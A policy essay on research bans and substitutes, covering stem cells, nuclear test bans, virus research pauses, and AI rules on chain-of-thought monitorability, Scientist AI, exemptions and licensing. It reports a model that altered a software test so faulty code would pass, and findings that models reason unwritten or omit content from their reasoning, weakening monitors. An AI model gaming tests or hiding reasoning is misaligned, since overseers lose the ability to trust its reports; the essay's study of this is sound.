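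In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that they had turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In November 2007 Yamanaka's team and James Thomson's team in Wisconsin separately did the same with human cells, without destroying any embryos.

Supporters of President Bush's 2001 stem cell policy took this as proof that the policy had worked. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in the Washington Post that month that events had vindicated the president. There is some evidence for the claim. Yamanaka has said that moral concern about using embryos was one of his motives, and Japan had its own strict rules on human embryonic cells. But he has also said that he wanted to avoid competing with the many larger laboratories already trying to turn embryonic cells into other tissues.

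The timing and place of the discovery suggest that American restrictions did not produce it. Yamanaka worked in Japan with Japanese public money, and his 2006 experiments used mouse cells, which the American policy did not cover. Bush did not order the NIH to support alternatives to embryonic cells until June 2007, ten months after the mouse paper.

The method came out of embryonic stem cell research. Takahashi and Yamanaka started with 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells. They put all 24 into mouse cells, found that a few cells changed, then removed genes one at a time until they had the four that mattered. Without years of work on embryonic cells, they would not have had the list of 24 genes. Thomson and Alan Leshner, then head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, made this argument in the Washington Post in December 2007.

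Researchers also needed embryonic cells to evaluate reprogrammed ones. Scott, McCormick and colleagues reported in *Democracy Derived?* (2011) that more than half of the 2010 papers on human reprogrammed cells also used embryonic cells. Early comparisons with embryonic cells showed that reprogrammed cells could keep chemical traces of the tissue they came from, which might affect how they behaved in a patient. Later comparisons of genetically matched embryonic and reprogrammed cells found few consistent differences. Reprogrammed cells have not fully replaced embryonic cells. Of two small trials of cell transplants for Parkinson's disease published together in *Nature* in 2025, one used embryonic cells and the other used reprogrammed cells.

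The premise about reward is therefore the doubtful one here. Moral unease about embryos probably helped motivate the search for a substitute, but nobody has shown that the American funding rules did. The other premises hold well, partly because the restriction was incomplete. Researchers could still study mouse embryos and the approved human lines, so they could learn what the substitute had to do and test whether it worked. If a legislature banned an AI training method completely, researchers developing a replacement could not compare it with new models trained the old way.

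### Warheads without test explosions

The United States exploded a nuclear device under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992, after more than 1,000 earlier tests. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium. The law allowed a few more tests after that, mainly for safety, but President Clinton extended the moratorium instead. The moratorium was meant to discourage other countries from building weapons, not to make weapons research safer. It left the weapons laboratories without their main way of checking that a warhead would explode when it should and not otherwise.

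In late 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to create a programme, now called stockpile stewardship, to do that checking in other ways. Each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. Scientists simulate how any defect would affect an explosion and run experiments to check the simulations. At Los Alamos, for example, a giant X-ray machine photographs a mock warhead core, made without weapons plutonium, as explosives crush it. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists detonate explosives next to real plutonium in arrangements that cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

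In the 1990s officials expected the programme to cost about $4.5 billion a year. The National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel to reproduce some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, cost about $3.5 billion to build. In December 2022 one of its capsules released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers delivered, which physicists had been trying to achieve for decades. The programme also paid for a series of supercomputers. The one from late 1996 could do about a trillion calculations a second, and El Capitan, fully operational in 2024, could do more than a million times as many.

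The results have been good, as far as anyone can tell without a nuclear test. The directors of the weapons laboratories assess the stockpile every year, and for more than 25 years they reported no problem that required a nuclear test. In 2006 an outside panel of scientists reviewed the laboratories' research on ageing plutonium and found that most warhead cores should last at least a century, far longer than planners had assumed. The National Academies concluded in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing, provided it kept funding the work.

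Critics of the programme reply that the simulations rely on data from past test explosions. As engineers replace ageing parts, each warhead becomes a little less like the design that was tested, so the simulations might be wrong in a way that only a test would reveal. C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told senators in 1999 that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty.

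Skills are another weakness, because most of the designers who took part in nuclear tests have retired. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that when engineers needed to make more of a classified material for an old warhead, code-named Fogbank, few records of the process survived and nearly everyone who knew it had gone. The work fell behind by at least a year. Although this was a failure of manufacturing rather than testing, it suggests how easily a field can lose knowledge that nobody is using. Disarmament campaigners, by contrast, complain that the programme works too well and helps the laboratories design new weapons.

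All four premises hold reasonably well for nuclear testing, mainly because Congress deliberately funded a substitute. The stewardship programme gave physicists better computers, unique experiments and secure careers. If Congress had only banned the tests, many of them would probably have found other jobs.

The programme had an advantage that AI safety research lacks. American warheads changed slowly after 1992, so decades-old test data remained relevant. Safety researchers could similarly study a fixed set of AI models if developers stopped producing new ones. But if developers keep using permitted methods to build stronger models, data from the old models will quickly become less useful.

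### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

The bills described so far would restrict methods that lawmakers consider dangerous in themselves. A legislature could also ban a method because it destroys a safety tool. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. People or other AI models can read this text and step in if it shows that something is wrong. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that wrote of its plan to "fudge" a software test and then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

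*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for preserving the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. It was written jointly by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations. It argues that models need to write things down to solve hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long division, so the text gives a real, though incomplete, view of how a model reaches its decisions. It calls this opportunity "fragile" and asks developers to consider it when they choose how to train models.

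In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak described several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. They might reward a model for reasoning that looks good, which would teach it to write such reasoning whether or not it matches what the model does. Other kinds of training might have the same effect indirectly. Korbak worried most that developers might adopt new designs in which a model reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words.

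A law could forbid either practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body supported by the leading developers, already advises developers to avoid the first where they can in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). But a precise ban would be difficult to write. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that reinforcement learning damages readability in some settings and leaves it intact in others, depending on what it rewards. Some training on the reasoning text even makes it easier to read. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language because the model had been mixing several. A ban on all training of the written reasoning would forbid that too, while a ban on training that makes reasoning "misleading" would require a way to predict which training does so.

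*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tests its predictions by training models. A ban written too broadly would prevent experiments of this kind, even though they provide the best evidence on which methods the ban should cover. An exception for small models would probably solve most of this problem.

New designs are harder to deal with because they might save money. Delaney and colleagues call the cost to a developer of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax", and they argue that its size determines which policies would work. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year running a readable model. If an unreadable model could do the same work for $98 million, a voluntary agreement among companies might hold. If the unreadable model cost only $50 million, each company would be strongly tempted to switch before its competitors did, and a national law might be needed.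 If foreign companies could also halve their costs this way, a national law might not last without an international agreement.

Nobody outside the companies knows enough to say how large the tax is. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that companies regularly report how much reasoning their designs let a model do without writing it down, and that outsiders check the reports. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four. A legislature could require companies to disclose this information now, before deciding whether to ban anything.

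Of the AI proposals, this one fits the substitution argument best. The permitted method is already standard practice, so a ban would only have to keep companies using it. Existing research on monitoring would still apply because the features of the models that it relies on would stay the same. The ban would also remove each company's fear that a competitor might gain an advantage by switching methods first.

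The weak premise is that the permitted method will stay safer, and new evidence has weakened it further. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One test used mathematics problems and measured their difficulty by how long a strong student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

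A model that can reason more internally needs to write less down, so its written reasoning becomes less informative even if every word is honest. A ban on training that distorts the written reasoning would not prevent this, and a ban on new model designs would not either if the ability grows as developers improve ordinary models. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that scaling up models might by itself make monitoring less reliable.

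Companies now give agents tasks that take a person many hours, and a model probably still has to write a good deal to finish one. But if unwritten reasoning improved by the same factor again, the 40 minutes would become nearly four and a half hours. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

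A legislature could instead set a minimum score on a test of how well people can monitor the finished model, perhaps using the metric that Guan and colleagues propose. This rule would cover a loss of readability from any cause, but it would not be a method ban. As with a capability ban, a developer might learn only after training that its model had failed, and might not know how to fix it.

AISI has not asked for a law. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop shared practices with industry. Delaney and colleagues likewise recommend steps that would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be, including tests whose results developers publish and a system for checking compliance. They also want outside researchers to work on ways to control models that do not reason in words, in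 case efforts to preserve readable reasoning fail. AISI's results make this last recommendation look more urgent.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to replace the dominant approach to AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

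The Scientist AI designed by Bengio and colleagues has two main parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The researchers think an ordinary language model can pick up goals from imitating what people write and from reinforcement learning. A Scientist AI would instead treat a person's statement as evidence to explain. If a chief executive wrote that a drug was safe, it would consider whether the drug was safe and why an executive might say so.

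The Scientist AI could help with scientific research and check the actions of ordinary agents. Suppose an agent tries to change the settings of a power station. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the change would cause serious harm, and software blocks the change if the estimate is above a limit set by people. The check depends on the accuracy of the estimates, but if the design works, the system making them would have no goal that a particular answer would serve.

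It is still uncertain whether the approach will work. The 2025 paper described a research plan, not a finished system. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system with about $30 million from donors. Each company that California's SB 27 would cover spends more than thirty times that amount on frontier research every year. By early 2026 LawZero had not released anything that could compete with the leading commercial models.

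The proposal to ban the most capable long-term planning agents, which Bengio helped to write, would remove Scientist AI's most powerful competitor, but companies would not necessarily adopt Scientist AI as a result. Customers pay for agents that get work done, and a company that could no longer sell an agent that plans over months would probably sell one that plans over days. Companies tend to switch to the permitted method most similar to the banned one, which may be only slightly safer. For Scientist AI to benefit, the ban would also have to cover these close substitutes, or somebody would have to fund Scientist AI.

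Scientist AI also may not be safer, because a system that only answers questions can become part of an agent. A user could ask which of ten actions would most increase a company's profits, have software carry out the chosen action, and repeat the process. The arrangement as a whole would pursue a goal even though the model had none. A ban on training agents would not prevent this, because the model would have been trained only to answer questions.

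*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how long an agent may act without human involvement, regardless of how its developer built it. In the simplest version, the regulator raises the limit one step at a time. For example, it can allow sequences of ten actions if experience shows that sequences of nine carry very low risk. Osogami argues that this is better than limiting the computation used in training, since agents now get much of their ability from computation they use while they work.

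In that simplest form, the rule would be slow. If regulators needed a week of experience before allowing each extra action, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 19 years. Osogami's full version is faster because it also allows sequences that are similar enough to known safe ones, but regulators would have to define "similar enough". The rule would still give companies a reason to build systems that consult people often, and a Scientist AI would suit that role well.

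Existing interpretability methods might well work on a Scientist AI, since it would probably still be a large neural network. Research on monitoring agents or preventing them from cheating on long tasks would be much less useful for a system that takes no actions, although people would need less of it.

### A required share for risk reduction

SB 27 comes closest to funding a substitute, at the companies' expense. Besides capping the share of computing power for frontier research, the bill would let California's emergency services office require large developers to devote a minimum share to reducing risk. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

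A company that reaches its research cap has spare chips, and the most profitable use for them is to serve more customers. A cap alone would therefore steer computing power towards sales. A rule that also set a minimum share for safety would direct some of it there.

White reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of the bill, said basic safety practices exist but companies "largely are not doing them" because they fear falling behind. If he is right, a requirement on all the large developers would help, since none would lose ground to the others by complying. Reactions inside the companies have been mostly favourable, though Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee had doubts about setting caps as a fraction of computing power. The same doubts could apply to a minimum set that way.

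The amount of new research the requirement produced would depend on what companies were already doing. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the office requires it to use 10 percent of them for reducing risk. If the company already uses 8 percent that way, the rule adds 2,000 chips. It might add none if the company could relabel existing work as risk reduction, such as making its chatbot less likely to invent facts.

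Computing power may also be the wrong thing to require, because for many kinds of safety research, people who can judge the results are scarcer than chips. Ten thousand chips could run 480,000 of Chen and colleagues' half-hour experiments a day, far more than any safety team could check. Monitoring the company's own agents would use much more computing power and would be worthwhile, but it would produce little new knowledge.

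The office could deal with part of this if it let companies meet the minimum by giving computing time to outside researchers. Universities and non-profits have people who can judge safety research but often lack the chips.

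## Pauses, exemptions and licences

Computing time is of little use to outside researchers if the law forbids the experiments they want to run. A legislature that wants to ban a training method but keep the safety research that depends on it must let some people continue using the method. It must also decide who grants permission, how long a decision takes, what applicants have to show, and who is left unprotected. The table compares four designs.

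| Design | Who decides | How fast | Test | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with case-by-case release | The agency that funds the work | Two months to three years in the main example | Whether the experiment is likely to create the danger | Projects that get no exception |
| Testing defence | A minister | After regulations and an authorisation | Whether the minister has authorised the tester | Every other tester |
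| Standing exemption | The researcher, then a court if someone objects | At once | Whether the work fits the wording | People and purposes the drafters did not list |
| Licence | A regulator | Months | Whether the applicant has shown the work is safe enough | Groups that cannot afford to apply |

### Twenty-one virus projects

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. In 2011, two laboratories altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work would show which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

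On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of safety accidents at federal laboratories as the reason. According to HHS, the federal health department, the pause applied to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them. It would last until the government adopted a new policy.

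At first nobody knew exactly which projects the pause covered. HHS said at the time that the NIH had written to the leaders of 18 projects, asking them to assess whether it applied to their work, and had then discussed the details of their experiments. Discover reports that 21 projects lost funding and that the NIH made exceptions for ten of them over the next three years. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2011 experiments, told KCUR (2014) that his further bird flu studies would now stop, although the government had already approved them, and that he needed guidance on several other projects.

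The hardest case resembled an AI model organism because researchers were making a virus more harmful to a mammal for a protective purpose. MERS does not make ordinary mice ill, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines and drugs were adapting the virus until it did. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as covering projects intended to make a virus more dangerous, and under that test the mouse work might have continued. The official wording covered projects expected to have that result, whatever their intent, so the work stopped. The NIH let several MERS projects resume in December 2014, about two months later.

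Two months is a modest delay for a vaccine programme, but three years is a long one. Routine surveillance could continue because the pause allowed tests on naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. Kawaoka warned that repeated pauses would delay progress against influenza. Critics replied that the same mutation can behave differently in different strains, so the paused experiments would help surveillance less than he hoped. Nobody has measured the pause's effect the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, and 21 projects are probably too few for that method.

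When the pause ended in December 2017, a review panel in the health department replaced it. Funding agencies had to send the panel any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic germ more dangerous, and its members considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. Vaccine development and the sampling of natural viruses were exempt. By January 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps few proposals qualified, but the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies may have failed to refer some. The department also kept the panel members' names secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the panel's decisions.

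President Trump started a second pause with an executive order on 5 May 2025. The first pause covered three kinds of virus, but this one covered research on any disease-causing organism or toxin if the research could have serious consequences for society. The order also ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight. By late July the NIH had told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the deadline passed in early September without one, so laboratories had no published criteria for ending the pause.

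Releasing projects from the pause case by case worked reasonably well in 2014 because the NIH already had a file on every project. An AI regulator would have no such files, and one company can run more experiments in a day than the NIH funds in a year. The regulator would therefore have to approve whole programmes of work, and would learn less about each experiment in them.

### Permission to test for illegal images

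British law makes it a crime to make or possess child abuse images, including images made by AI. A tester who asked an image generator for one, to check that it would refuse, risked committing that crime if the model produced it. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk". Developers therefore couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

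The government's Crime and Policing Bill already included a power to authorise testing for such images. In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, proposed a wider version that also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

The Act also bans AI models optimised to make child abuse images. Anyone who adapts, possesses or supplies one can go to prison for up to five years, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The ban is not aimed at developers of general image models. Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have their own defences.

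Everyone else depends on the Secretary of State, who must make regulations under the Act and then authorise particular testers. A tester without an authorisation has no more legal protection than before. The start date is also unclear. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 for the whole Act, but Dave (2026), in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*, notes that the government is bringing its provisions into force on different dates.

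American testers have had less help from federal law. It offers a narrow defence to someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That might protect a person who came across one by accident, but it is unlikely to protect a company that needs to send a model thousands of requests. Companies can instead test separately whether a model will make legal pornography and whether it will draw ordinary pictures of children, then guess whether it could combine the two, though they might wrongly conclude that it could or that it couldn't.

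Ministerial authorisation suits testing that involves abuse images because few organisations need to do it and nobody wants the material to circulate. It would suit AI safety research less well, because a minister could easily authorise the AI Security Institute and the largest companies but would probably not know about a doctoral student with a good idea.

### Exemptions that need no permission

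The European Union's AI Act exempts research without requiring an application. It does not cover models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

This works because the Act mainly regulates products, so its rules can start to apply at the point of sale with little loss. A moratorium on recursive self-improvement (RSI) could not copy the second exclusion. A company that lets AI agents build its next model is developing a product that has not yet reached the market, so the exclusion would cover what the moratorium was meant to stop.

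The first exclusion, by contrast, is too narrow. Much of companies' safety research also improves their products, as Delaney and colleagues found, so safety is rarely its sole purpose. A strict reading would protect universities but not the companies with the strongest models.

The effect of a ban depends heavily on which people and purposes it exempts, as American copyright law shows. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even when they want to use the work lawfully. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, including one that lets security researchers break software locks in good faith to look for flaws.

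One exemption from the US ban on breaking digital locks on copyrighted works covers text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of films or books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended letting researchers at other non-profit universities log in to a university's collection for their own projects, but not download it. If an AI law defined researchers the same way for its own exemption, METR would not qualify, because it is a non-profit but not a university.

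Copyright owners can also ask universities how they protect these collections. During the 2024 review, some opponents of the exemption sent researchers letters asking such questions, and another federal agency called the letters' timing, targeting and tone "disturbing". The Copyright Office shared the concern but still gave trade associations the same right to ask. A similar right in an AI law would let a developer pressure outsiders who test its models.

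In the same review, Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said the lack of legal protection had a chilling effect. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote that such research is valuable.

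The Copyright Office recommended against exempting this research from Section 1201, although it called the research socially important. It found that the obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which let them close a tester's account and which an exemption would not change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that this reasoning helped testers, because the office also made clear that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate Section 1201. That reduced one legal risk but did not help researchers whose accounts had been closed. HackerOne (2025), a security company that took part in the review, was still asking the White House for clear protections a year later.

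The next review of exemptions is under way. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it meant to renew every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which faces a full review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The office has grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and will take comments until 22 March 2027. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. If this round again leaves out AI safety testers, they will probably have to wait until 2030 for an exemption.

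### What a licence would involve

A licensing system requires organisations to get approval before they start work, as fertility clinics must in Britain. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how such a system might work for AI and which parts an American court might strike down. Before training began, a developer would have to make a case that the model would be safe. The regulator would compare the case with published standards, then check the model again before release. It might also require precautions against accidents, such as keeping the system off the internet and preventing anyone from copying its weights out. Mark and Scher take these ideas from the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors.

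They focus on licences to release models and on rules that would keep AI research secret, so applying their analysis to a ban on a training method takes some interpretation. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the work a starting point for later research.

Free speech is the least settled issue. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, discuss and teach them, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. If it protects anything a developer needs a licence to do, the licence requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that people must get approval before they speak. Courts accept such a rule if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal.

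A flat ban on publishing research would be much more likely to be struck down in court. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Officials in that case could point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests, whereas evidence about superintelligence is bound to be more speculative.

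Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on AI development would come close to this kind of restraint, but the risk is probably lower for a ban on self-improvement. Running a training loop in a data centre is closer to operating a machine than to publishing an article, and Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts upheld limits on what software does. A ban would be easier to defend in court if it prohibited running certain systems but left people free to write about them. That would also protect much theoretical safety research, though it would let capability researchers share ideas for use after the moratorium.

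Agency authority is a more practical obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license AI development without a new law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, can write standards but cannot enforce them. The statute creating Khanna's proposed agency would need to state its powers plainly. These limits apply to federal agencies, so they would not stop California from passing McNerney's moratorium.

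Even a properly authorised agency might be too slow. A major federal rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in final review, a total of 240 days before counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. The agency would also need approval to put the same questions to ten or more applicants. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Congress can waive these requirements, and Mark and Scher recommend that it do so.

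The last constraint is due process, the duty to treat people fairly before taking something from them. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be at fault. A laboratory that already held a licence could expect a hearing before losing it, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food before a hearing, for example. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed, so that a company never acquires an indefinite right to continue.

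These protections would help safety researchers as much as developers. A small non-profit with a promising experiment needs a prompt decision and a right of appeal even more than a large company does, because it can't afford to pay its staff while it waits.

### Why refusing money is easier

Most of these difficulties disappear when the government merely declines to fund research. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that they did not use the money to counsel patients about abortion. Clinic staff could still discuss abortion in programmes with other funding. A researcher who loses a grant can likewise look for another sponsor.

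A scientist who applies for a grant has no established right to it, so a refusal seldom requires a hearing, though cancelling an existing grant is more open to challenge. Rules about grants are also exempt from the federal requirement for public comment. The government could therefore start the 2014 virus pause at once. It could stop new grants, but it could only encourage people already doing such experiments, whoever was funding them, to stop voluntarily, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported. The 2025 order had the same limit. It suspended federal funding, but for private work it asked officials for a strategy and for proposed legislation where they lacked authority.

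In 2013 the Supreme Court limited the government's power to attach conditions to funding, ruling that it could not require American organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS. Congress could therefore forbid a university to spend a federal grant on self-improving AI, but it would have a weaker legal case for requiring the university to oppose such research in general.

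Unfortunately, legislators have an incentive to choose the restriction that would hardly affect frontier developers, because it is the easiest to pass and defend in court.

### A draft exemption, tested

Suppose a federal moratorium forbids anyone to use AI systems to design or carry out the training of a general-purpose model. The following exemption tries to keep the safety research:

1. An organisation may do restricted training without applying if it uses less than 10^22 operations in any 30 days, counting all companies under common control. The model it starts from must have taken less than 10^25 operations to train.
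2. For larger projects or stronger starting models, the organisation must first file a plan with its research question, the score its AI systems will try to raise, its precautions and a limit on computing. The agency has 21 days to refuse, and must show that the score does not measure safety or that the precautions are inadequate. If it does not reply, the project may start. Applicants can appeal to a court.
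3. The organisation must give the agency full records within six months, including failures. It may not use a method from an exempt project in a product or a larger training run until it has published the method.
4. Nobody commits an offence by testing or studying a model because someone else built it unlawfully. Developers may not enforce contract terms against good-faith testing.
5. The application form is part of this law, and the ordinary rules on paperwork and public comment do not apply to it.

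Without the last clause, the ban could take effect immediately while the agency spent about nine months getting its form approved.

This draft would suit a sincere university group. If the group repeated Chen and colleagues' search for ways to fix ten faults, with about 150 half-hour training runs for each fault, it would need about 750 hours on one chip. An H100 running at full speed takes about 2,800 hours to perform 10^22 operations, so the group could begin without asking anyone for permission.

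Its starting model would also qualify. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. A model with 7 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens would have taken

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 operations,

well below 10^25. The group would need to file a plan only when it wanted to check its findings on a frontier model. It might have trouble if its question was too open-ended for a score, and the agency should probably accept a written description in such cases.

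A company that wanted to relabel capability work as safety research would try the small-project clause first. With 100,000 chips it could use up the monthly allowance in about two minutes, but fine-tuning can take little enough computing to fit within it. Because of the limit on starting models, the company has to file a plan if it wants its agents to make many small improvements to its best model. Otherwise, it could do this without ever needing permission.

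A company might propose research to reduce false statements, a safety aim with commercial value, and the agency would probably have to approve it. The publication rule would then be the main check, because the company would have to give its competitors the method before profiting from it. Some capability research would still be approved, but the company would have less reason to disguise it as safety research. A few methods, such as a better way to remove a model's safeguards, should not be published. The agency could keep those confidential, provided the company did not use them either.

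The company could also overwhelm the agency. If it filed 500 plans at once and each took a reviewer three working days, twenty reviewers could finish only about 100 in three weeks, and roughly 400 would be approved by default. The draft therefore needs a limit on how many plans one organisation can have under review. A limit of ten would be enough for most universities and would force a large company to choose its most important projects.

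An evaluator without a licence gets more protection here than from the British testing defence. If a small non-profit discovers that a model it is testing came from an illegal self-improvement loop, clause 4 lets it finish the tests and publish the results. To test whether the model can improve itself, the non-profit can let it train a small model under clause 1. Letting the model retrain a copy of itself would require filing a plan, because the starting model would be too large. This requirement is reasonable because the model might succeed in improving itself.

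Clause 4 stops a developer from enforcing its terms against an honest tester, but it does not require the developer to share an unreleased model or internal records. Anthropic could still drop part of an assessment midway, as it did with METR's. To prevent that, the legislature would have to require developers to give evaluators access.
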